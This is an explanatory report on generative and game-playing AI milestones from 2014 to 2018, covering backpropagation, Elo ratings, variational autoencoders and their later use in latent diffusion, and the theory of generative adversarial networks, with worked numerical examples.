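# Milestones in generative and game-playing AI, 2014 to 2018: VAEs, GANs, WaveNet, the Transformer, AlphaZero and the Dota 2 bot

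## AI in 2013 and the terms needed to follow what came next

Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018, researchers published a series of results on artificial intelligence programs that generate images, speech and text, and on programs that play games. A few of these results came to represent how fast the whole field was moving. The generative ones are the variational autoencoder and the generative adversarial network, two ways of training a neural network to produce new images; WaveNet, a speech generator from the London company DeepMind; and the Transformer, a network design from Google for handling text. The game-playing programs are DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go; AlphaZero, which also played chess and the Japanese game shogi; and a bot from the San Francisco company OpenAI that played the video game Dota 2 one-on-one.

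All of these milestones rest on neural networks, which by 2013 had only recently come back into favour. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s because they believed training would get stuck at poor solutions. A small group revived the work around 2006. The first success was in speech recognition, where a network set a record on a small-vocabulary benchmark in 2009, and by 2012 networks developed from it were running in Android phones. That same year, a network from Hinton's group in Toronto almost halved the error rate in object recognition, and computer vision researchers quickly adopted neural networks.

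### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. These pass through layers of simple units to produce an output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. By 2013 the usual choice was the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

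Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has two weights. In this example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit computes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which passes unchanged because it is positive. The second weight is 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The loss is half the squared error, ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18. The slopes are calculated backwards, starting with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its slope is −0.6 × 1 = −0.6.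 The first weight affects the output only through the hidden unit, so its slope is the product along that path, −0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.48. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should increase. Raising each weight by one tenth of the size of its slope gives 0.548 and 0.46, which raises the output to about 0.50 and reduces the loss to about 0.12.

That backward pass is backpropagation, which LeCun and colleagues call "nothing more than a practical application of the chain rule". It computes every slope with only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would give the same slopes, but networks of the period could have hundreds of millions of weights, so a single step would take hundreds of millions of runs. Engineers also save computation by estimating the gradient from a few examples at a time (stochastic gradient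 descent), and they judge the finished network on examples that were not used in training. Backpropagation requires a usable slope at every step from weight to loss. A random draw in the middle of the network has none, a problem that comes up again with the variational autoencoder.

### Classifying data and generating it

The speech and vision records both came from networks that took in a rich signal and put out a label. In June 2014, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues observed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that deep learning's most striking successes so far had come from discriminative models of this kind, and that deep generative models had had "less of an impact". A classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, while a generative model captures the probability distribution of the images themselves, so anyone with the model can sample new images from it.

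The natural way to fit either one is by likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. A model that puts heads at 0.5 gives that sequence a probability of 0.125. A model that puts heads at 0.7 gives it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, so it fits better. Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting the weights until the training data are as probable as possible. In practice everyone uses the logarithm, which turns the product over examples into a sum. The difficulty is that probabilities must add up to one, so a model can raise the probability of the training images only by lowering it elsewhere. Without this constraint, likelihood would not measure how well the model fits.

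For a classifier, turning scores into probabilities takes little computation. The network produces a positive score for each of, for example, 1,000 labels, then divides each score by their total. A model that scores whole images has to divide by the total over every possible image, and there are 2<sup>784</sup> (about 10<sup>236</sup>) possible black-and-white images just 28 pixels on a side. Boltzmann machines, a prominent family of generative models before 2014, have this form, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe the total (the partition function) as intractable in all but the most trivial cases. Researchers estimated it with Markov chains, long sequences of small random changes to a sample, but the chains tended to stay among similar samples and cover the full range too slowly. Generative models also benefited less than classifiers from rectified linear units, which worked poorly with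 these chains because the units' outputs have no upper limit and can grow out of control in a feedback loop.

Latent variables offer a way to avoid the giant total. These are unobserved numbers from which the model makes an image: draw a short vector *z* from a simple distribution such as a bell curve, feed it to a network, and read off an image *x*. Producing samples this way is easy. Scoring a given image is not, because it could have come from many different values of *z*, and its likelihood adds up all of them:

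$$p(x)=\int p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,dz$$

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, point out that this integral is intractable even when *p*(*x*|*z*) comes from a neural network with one nonlinear hidden layer. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 20 latent numbers would take 10<sup>20</sup> runs of the network for one image. Sampling *z* at random also works poorly, because almost every draw produces an image nothing like the one in question.

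Much of the generative work after 2013 avoids computing that sum and that integral directly. Variational autoencoders replace the likelihood with a lower bound that a computer can evaluate. The gap between the two is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Generative adversarial networks don't use the likelihood. WaveNet produces sound one sample at a time, so each step is a small classification problem with a sum that takes little compute. Language models built on the Transformer, such as GPT, treat text the same way, using an operation called attention to combine information from different positions.

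### Rewards, self-play and ratings

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, without the correct answers that come with a classifier's training examples. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that reflects how good the action was. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In a board game, the reward usually comes only at the end, as a win or a loss, so the agent has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit.

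The two main functions are the policy and the value function. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games (Plaat, 2026), a policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and a value *V*(*s*) gives the expected future reward from that state. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a position that leads to a win 70% of the time and a loss 30% of the time has a value of 0.4. A program can turn a value function into a policy with little extra work by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best.

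The backgammon program TD-Gammon, which Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, chose its moves this way. After each move, the training rule shifted the network's estimate for the earlier position towards its estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network played both sides, a method called self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself and so always has an opponent near its own strength. Because the network started from random weights, its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

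For the versions that played champions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features and, later, a shallow search. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

The other reference point from the 1990s is Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, whose strength came instead from fast search and a great deal of human chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe an evaluation function with over 8,000 features, covering such things as king safety and pawn structure, which they built into 480 special-purpose chips. In May 1997 the machine beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5. In searches longer than a minute, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. This approach did not carry over to Go. Plaat writes that nobody devised an effective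 evaluation function for Go by hand. Go programs improved once they adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves, but in 2013 they were still much weaker than the champions.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined reinforcement learning with deep networks. Researchers at DeepMind trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, to play Atari video games. The network took raw pixels as input and produced an estimate of future reward. The researchers presented it as the first deep-learning model to learn control directly from input of that size.

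Comparing players, human or machine, calls for a scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences count. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and a draw is worth half a point, then A's expected score per game, in the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives for chess, is

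$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, 200 points to 0.76 and 400 points to 0.91. The formula can also convert a match result into a rating gap. A player with 30 wins and 70 draws in 100 games scores 0.65 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 points, so a player can go unbeaten with a fairly modest lead.

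Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, and real results can differ from the formula's predictions. Milvang analysed 53,305 chess tournaments from 2010 to 2014 and found that results did not follow the probabilities in the international chess federation's tables. In March 2024, the federation compressed its ratings to bring results and probabilities back into line. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, that frequent draws in high-level chess tend to compress the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go.

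### What makes a result a milestone

People who call a result a milestone may mean that it met a recognised standard, supplied a method others built on, or arrived ahead of forecasts. Deep Blue met a recognised standard when it defeated the human world champion in a regulation match, which won its team the Fredkin prize. TD-Gammon supplied a method. It came out slightly behind in its test series against the best humans, but Plaat credits it with inspiring the work on neural networks and self-play that led to the Atari player and AlphaGo. AlphaGo arrived ahead of forecasts when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. According to Plaat, experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

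A result can be a milestone in one of these senses and not in the others, and each sense needs different evidence. Passing a bar means only as much as the test used, and a short match in a dice game proves little. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG won such a match against the reigning world champion, but Tesauro reports Robertie's estimate that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. That would make it weaker than the version of TD-Gammon that lost its 1991 series, for which the figure was 0.2 to 0.25. Influence takes years to show. Surprise partly reflects the forecasters, since it depends on who they were and what they based their forecasts on.

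The next sections are about generation first and then games, so their dates overlap. The report covers images and text up to the end of 2018, then goes back to 2015 for Go.

| Date | Field | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Images | Kingma and Welling publish the variational autoencoder |
| December 2013 | Games | DeepMind's network learns Atari games from raw pixels |
| June 2014 | Images | Goodfellow and colleagues publish generative adversarial networks |
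| October 2015 | Games | AlphaGo beats the European Go champion Fan Hui |
| March 2016 | Games | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| September 2016 | Speech | DeepMind presents WaveNet |
| May 2017 | Games | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, 3–0 |
| June 2017 | Text | Google researchers publish the Transformer |
| August 2017 | Games | OpenAI's bot beats professionals at one-on-one Dota 2 |
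| October 2017 | Games | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games |
| December 2017 | Games | Silver and colleagues release the AlphaZero preprint on chess, shogi and Go |
| June 2018 | Text | OpenAI publishes GPT, its first pretrained Transformer language model |
| October 2018 | Text | Google publishes BERT, another pretrained language model |
| December 2018 | Images | Nvidia researchers publish StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces |
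| December 2018 | Games | The full AlphaZero paper appears in *Science* |

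## Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few latent variables, and the decoder turns them back into an image. After training, the decoder can generate new images from random values of the latent variables. Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, published the method in December 2013.

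"Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" presents a method for fitting a latent-variable model to a large dataset even when the model's posterior is intractable. The posterior, *p*(*z*|*x*), is the distribution of latent vectors that could have produced a given image *x*. By Bayes' rule it equals *p*(*x*|*z*)*p*(*z*)/*p*(*x*), and the denominator is the intractable likelihood integral from the previous section. Expectation–maximisation, the standard way to fit such models, needs the exact posterior, so it cannot be used. Sampling methods do not need it, but they take many random steps for every image, which is too slow for a large dataset.

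Kingma and Welling's encoder learns to approximate the posterior. For each image, it outputs a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), usually a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each latent variable. Earlier variational methods fitted a separate distribution to every data point, but this encoder serves the whole dataset, so a new image needs only one pass through it.

Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, working at DeepMind, arrived at almost the same method in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (January 2014), which covers models with several layers of latent variables. Each team acknowledges that the other worked independently.

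### The lower bound

The derivation uses the KL divergence, which for two distributions *q* and *p* is

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Here E<sub>q</sub> means the average over draws from *q*. If *q* is a fair coin and *p* is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. Swapping the coins gives about 0.082, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

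Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, start from the log-likelihood, log *p*(*x*). It doesn't depend on *z*, so averaging it over draws of *z* from the encoder leaves it unchanged. Bayes' rule allows *p*(*x*) to be written as *p*(*x*,*z*)/*p*(*z*|*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*z*|*x*) then splits the logarithm in two:

$$\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)}\right]$$

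The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior. Nobody can compute it, but it can't be negative, so the other term can never exceed log *p*(*x*). That other term is the variational lower bound, also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Since *p*(*x*,*z*) = *p*(*z*)*p*(*x*|*z*), it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-D_{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

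The reconstruction term, E<sub>q</sub>[log *p*(*x*|*z*)], measures how probable the original image is after encoding and decoding. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior *p*(*z*), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the KL term, the encoder could give every training image its own tiny region of latent space. Reconstructions would be excellent, but a random draw from the prior would usually land in a region the decoder had not been trained on.

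Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. Improving the encoder narrows the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood, because that gap is exactly the error in the encoder's approximation. The decoder's updates raise the likelihood itself, at least approximately.

### The reparameterization trick

Training the encoder requires the gradient of the bound with respect to μ and σ, but backpropagation cannot differentiate through the random sampling of *z*. The naive estimator avoids this problem by multiplying the value of the objective at the sampled *z* by the gradient of log *q*(*z*|*x*). Its estimates are correct on average, but Kingma and Welling found them too noisy to be practical.

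Their solution was to move the randomness outside the network. Instead of drawing *z* directly, the program draws a number ε from a standard bell curve and computes

$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$$

*z* has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, so backpropagation can carry gradients through *z* to both.

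Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for one latent variable, and the draw is ε = 0.8. Then *z* = 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. Let the function *f*(*z*) = *z*² stand in for the reconstruction term. Its slope at 1.4 is 2.8, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}=2.8\times 1=2.8,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \sigma}=2.8\times 0.8=2.24$$

These are estimates from one draw. Over many draws they average out to the exact slopes, which are 2 and 1 because the average of *z*² is μ² + σ². For μ, the naive estimator gives 1.96 × 1.6 = 3.14 on the same draw. If ε were −0.8, it would give −0.58, which has the wrong sign, while the reparameterized estimate would be 1.2. The naive estimator's variance in this example is about 22 times as large, so it needs about 22 times as many draws for the same accuracy. The gap can be wider in practice. Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction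 cites an experiment in which even a sophisticated version of the naive estimator needed about 100 times as many samples. The naive estimator uses only the objective's value, a single number, while the reparameterized one uses its slope in every latent direction.

The KL term needs no sampling at all when both distributions are bell curves. For one latent variable it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+0.25-1+1.386\right)\approx 0.82$$

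Its slopes are 1 for μ and −1.5 for σ. Reducing this term therefore moves μ down towards 0 and σ up towards 1, where the encoder's output would match the prior.

Rezende and colleagues started from known formulas for the gradients of Gaussian averages. The formula for the spread requires second derivatives, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of latent variables, so they switched to the same change of variables.

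One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns each image in a small batch into values of μ and σ.
2. The program draws ε for each latent variable and computes *z*.
3. The decoder turns *z* into a prediction of the image, which gives the reconstruction term. The KL term comes from the formula.
4. Backpropagation computes the slopes for both networks, and every weight moves a little in the direction that raises the bound.

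With batches of 100 images, Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough.

### The experiments

Kingma and Welling tested the variational autoencoder on two small sets of greyscale images: MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Frey Face, a much smaller collection of pictures of one man's face. The main baseline was wake-sleep, a 1995 algorithm that also trains an encoder and a decoder. Wake-sleep uses two separate objectives, which together don't correspond to a bound on the likelihood. Both methods used the same encoder design, with 500 hidden units for MNIST and 200 for Frey Face.

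The first plots show the lower bound against the number of training samples processed, for latent vectors of several sizes. The VAE improved considerably faster than wake-sleep and reached a better value in every experiment. Adding unnecessary latent variables did not cause overfitting, which Kingma and Welling attribute to the regularising effect of the bound. Training took 20 to 40 minutes per million samples on an ordinary Intel processor.

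This comparison somewhat favours the VAE, which, unlike wake-sleep, directly optimises the quantity on the vertical axis. Another set of plots shows estimates of the likelihood itself on MNIST, for a small and a large training set. Those models had only three latent variables, because the estimates became unreliable with more. These plots also include Monte Carlo expectation–maximisation, which samples from the posterior separately for each image and could not be run efficiently on the full dataset.

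Kingma and Welling also trained models with just two latent variables and decoded a regular grid of points, producing a map on which one digit or facial expression gradually changes into another. They did not compare the quality of their images with that of images from other generators.

### Blurred samples and unused latent variables

VAE samples tend to be blurry. Kingma and Welling traced this in 2019 to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. This divergence penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a real image, but only slightly for giving some probability to images unlike any in the data. A model that can't fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely.

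Pixel-by-pixel losses also contribute to blurry samples. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given the latent vector, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which is grey. Kingma and Welling propose making the encoder, the decoder or both more flexible. Adversarial training, the subject of the next section, produced sharper samples.

The other well-known weakness is posterior collapse. For some or all latent variables, the encoder outputs the prior regardless of the image, which reduces their KL term to zero. Those variables then carry no information about the image, and the decoder ignores them. Collapse can happen early in training, when the decoder is still too poor for the latent variables to help much, and the model then has difficulty recovering. It is also common with powerful autoregressive decoders, which can model an image well from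 its own earlier pixels.

One remedy for posterior collapse is to raise the weight on the KL term slowly from 0 to 1 over many passes through the data. Another, called free bits, removes the benefit of pushing the KL term below a set minimum. Both are based on the assumption that the lower bound causes the collapse. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. They proved that for VAEs with linear networks, the bound adds no spurious local maxima to the likelihood objective, so collapse can occur even when training uses the exact likelihood. The proof covers only the linear case, but its predictions held up in their experiments with deep networks.

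van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, took a different approach with the vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE. Its latent variables are discrete. The model keeps a codebook of, for example, 512 vectors, and replaces each encoder output with the nearest one. The decoder sees only the codebook vectors. Choosing the nearest vector has no useful slope, so the program copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. Two extra loss terms draw the codebook vectors and the encoder outputs towards each other.

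During training, the prior gives all 512 entries equal probability, and the encoder always picks one. The KL term is then a constant, ln 512 (about 6.2) for each latent variable, so the model can't reduce it by discarding information. Once the VQ-VAE is trained, a separate autoregressive model learns which codes tend to occur together. To generate an image, that model produces a grid of codes, and the decoder turns them into pixels.

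On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the VQ-VAE did slightly worse on likelihood than the ordinary VAE it was meant to improve on, needing 4.67 bits per dimension compared with 4.51 (lower is better). An earlier discrete method needed 5.14. The VQ-VAE's advantage was in compressing 128 × 128 colour images to a 32 × 32 grid of codes, which took about 43 times fewer bits, with reconstructions that looked "only slightly blurrier than the originals". Van den Oord and colleagues also tried a powerful autoregressive decoder, the usual cause of collapse, but the model still preserved much of the layout of scenes from a 3D game environment with only 27 bits per image. On speech, reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation, and the model could decode the same recording in another speaker's voice.

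### A milestone of method

The VAE was important as a method because it let researchers train models with continuous latent variables using the same backpropagation and small batches they used for classifiers. It drew little public attention. It set no record on a widely followed benchmark, and its sample images were small grey digits and faces.

In May 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its first Test of Time award to "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes". The programme chairs had examined papers from the 2013 and 2014 conferences for lasting impact (ICLR, 2024). ICLR's *Test Of Time* page credits the paper with leading the integration of deep learning with scalable probabilistic inference, and with prompting many later probabilistic models and "encoding approaches". By 2024, image-generation systems used VAEs mainly for encoding.

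### From generator to compressor

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. By 2021 they produced excellent images, but every step ran a large network over all the pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest ones would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Most of the information in a digital image is detail that people can't see, so the researchers proposed compressing the image first and running the diffusion model on the compressed version.

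An autoencoder compresses the images. In the text-to-image model, it turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces the count of numbers by a factor of 48. The diffusion model generates such a grid, and the decoder converts it to pixels in one pass. The autoencoder needs training only once, and many diffusion models can then share it.

Rombach and colleagues trained a diffusion model to learn the actual distribution of the VAE's latents, so the latents no longer had to match the prior. They kept a KL term but gave it a weight of about one millionth, enough to keep the latents in a reasonable range. To prevent blur, they added an adversarial loss and a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features a recognition network extracts from them. They also tested a version with a codebook like VQ-VAE's.

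Latent diffusion is still the standard approach to image and video generation (Chen, Cai and colleagues, *Decoding Without a Decoder*, 2026). Video autoencoders compress time as well as space. They commonly reduce height and width by a factor of 8 and the number of frames by a factor of 4, according to *GRACE* (2026). The autoencoder in HunyuanVideo 1.5, the video model that *FrameForge* (2026) builds on, reduces height and width by a factor of 16.

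Some of these systems keep little of the 2013 method except the name. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes an autoencoder trained on billions of images without a KL term or an adversarial loss. Its developers found that the KL term limited how much information the latents could hold and conflicted with their goal of aligning the latents with features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. They still call the model a variational autoencoder, although its objective is no longer a variational bound.

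### Proposals to replace it

*An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several drawbacks of the autoencoder stage. Compression discards fine detail that the diffusion model can't recover. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images rather than to make them easy to generate. Decoding also takes time. Chen and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds to generate the latents of a five-second clip with a fast version of the video model Wan, and another 1.9 seconds to decode them.

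Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced the VAE's encoder with a pretrained vision network such as DINOv2, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a decoder. They argue that a VAE's latents record local appearance but little about what an image shows. A linear classifier using DINOv2 features identified the object in ImageNet photographs 84.5% of the time, compared with about 8% using latents from SD-VAE, the widely used autoencoder from the latent diffusion work.

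Standard diffusion models initially did much worse on the new latents. Researchers usually score generated images with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a classifier extracts from generated and real images; lower is better. A large diffusion model scored 23.08 with the new latents and 7.13 with SD-VAE's. Zheng and colleagues found that a network with a width below 768, the number of values at each latent position, couldn't reproduce even a single training image, and making it deeper barely helped. With a wider output stage and a different noise schedule, the score fell to 1.51, and to 1.13 when a second, weaker model helped steer the sampling.

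*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) then compared the approach with the VAE from FLUX, a leading image generator, under matched conditions. Training was 4.0 and 4.6 times faster with the representation autoencoder, as measured on two text-to-image benchmarks, and its advantage held for diffusion models from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters. But FLUX's VAE still reconstructed images more accurately. The gap was especially large for images of text (an FID of 0.64 against 1.62, where lower is better), which is a serious disadvantage for the representation autoencoder on posters or documents.

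*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved reconstruction by summing features from several layers of the vision network, and reached an FID of 1.06 on ImageNet after 80 passes through the data. Chen and colleagues report the same score for a model built on VAE latents, so this benchmark no longer separates the two approaches. Singh and colleagues suggest that training speed is now more informative than small gains in FID. The three papers on representation autoencoders share several authors, but the idea has spread. *Latent Bridge* (2026) uses a video version with 1,024 numbers at each position, compared with 16 in Wan 2.1's VAE.

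Other researchers want to remove the separate autoencoder. *LDM-is-AE* (2026) trains one network to do both compression and diffusion, and *SpeeDiff* (2026) trains a VAE and a diffusion model together from scratch. Chen and colleagues remove only the decoder. They give an existing diffusion model a single linear layer that produces the pixels at the final step, and retrain the model's last few blocks. On Wan, this reduced warping error, a measure of flicker between frames, by 23%. The diffusion model still works in the latent space of Wan's VAE, and the retraining still uses that VAE's encoder.

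## Generative adversarial networks, 2014 to 2018

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator. The generator does the same job as a VAE's decoder, but a GAN needs no encoder, no bound on the likelihood and no pixel-by-pixel comparison with a training image.

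Ian Goodfellow invented GANs in May 2014, at the end of a doctorate in Montreal. As Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, fellow students at a farewell party wanted to check a generator's images by comparing their average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products of triplets, with those of real photographs. Even a 1,000-pixel image has about 166 million triplets. Goodfellow suggested letting a second network learn which features to check. The others objected that training one network was hard enough without training another in the inner loop. Goodfellow tried it that night, mostly with code from an earlier paper, and the first run produced recognisable handwritten digits.

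### The two-player game

Write *D*(*x*) for the discriminator's output on image *x*, and *G*(*z*) for the image the generator makes from a random vector *z*. Goodfellow and colleagues defined a single quantity that the two networks push in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first average, over real images, is highest when *D* gives them a probability near 1. The second, over generated images, is highest when that probability is near 0. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.2 for every generated one has a value of ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. One that outputs 0.5 for everything has a value of 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39.

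One round of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of random vectors, runs them through the generator, and draws an equally large batch of real images.
2. It computes *V* on both batches and moves the discriminator's weights in the direction that raises *V*. It can repeat this *k* times, but Goodfellow and colleagues used *k* = 1, the cheapest choice.
3. It draws new random vectors and runs them through both networks. Backpropagation carries the slopes back through the discriminator into the generator, and only the generator's weights move, in the direction that lowers *V*.

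The generator never receives a training image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel of a generated image to increase *D*.

### Why the best generator matches the data

Suppose the generator is fixed, and *p*<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of its images. At any one image *x*, the contribution to *V* is *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*)). Setting the slope with respect to *D*(*x*) to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

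$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If the data have density 0.3 at a point and the generator has density 0.1, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. An output above 0.5 means the generator produces too few images there, and an output below 0.5 means it produces too many. The discriminator therefore estimates the ratio of two densities without computing either one, so a GAN avoids the intractable integral. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, calls estimating this ratio the key approximation that separates GANs from VAEs and Boltzmann machines.

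The theorem comes from putting *D*\* back into *V*. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, (*p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>g</sub>)/2. Each denominator in *D*\* and 1 − *D*\* is then 2*m*, and taking out the two factors of 2 leaves

$$V(D^*,G)=-\log 4+D_{KL}(p_{data}\,\|\,m)+D_{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)$$

Neither KL divergence can be negative, and both are zero only when *p*<sub>data</sub> = *m* = *p*<sub>g</sub>. The lowest value the generator can reach is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and it reaches this only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere. Half the sum of the two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the data are flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the generator simulates a fair coin, *V* is about −1.344, slightly above the minimum.

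Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this optimum if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and each update acts directly on the distribution *p*<sub>g</sub>. In practice, updates act on network weights, and Goodfellow acknowledges in his tutorial that the convergence proof, which depends on convexity, doesn't apply to such updates. Training may therefore not reach the optimum.

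### The generator's vanishing gradient

The formula also works poorly early in training. The generated images are obviously fake at that stage, so *D* is close to 0 on them, where log(1 − *D*) is almost flat.

The discriminator computes a raw score, the logit *a*, and converts it to a probability with the function *D* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a</sup>). The slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to *a* is −*D*. When *D*(*G*(*z*)) = 0.01, the slope is −0.01, so the generator receives almost no signal when its images are at their worst. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) rather than lower log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))). The slope of log *D* is 1 − *D*, which is 0.99 at the same point, or 99 times as steep. Both versions push the logit upwards, and their slopes are equal in size at *D* = 0.5.

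No theorem supports the replacement. With two different objectives, the game no longer has a single value function, and Goodfellow describes the change as a heuristic meant only to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

### Scoring generated images

A GAN can produce images but doesn't provide a way to calculate how probable a given test image is, so Goodfellow and colleagues used a Parzen window estimate. They placed a narrow bell curve on each of a large set of generated images and measured the log-likelihood of real test images under the resulting mixture. On MNIST digits the GAN scored 225, ahead of 214 for the best earlier model in the comparison. On the Toronto Face Database it scored 2057, behind a stacked autoencoder's 2110. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the GAN's samples were at least competitive with those of existing methods.

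Even that mixed result meant little, because the estimate can score a trivial model above real data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested the estimate on a model that stored 10,000 cluster centres computed from the MNIST training images and output one of them at random. The model scored 313, higher than the 243 for real training images, even though its true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

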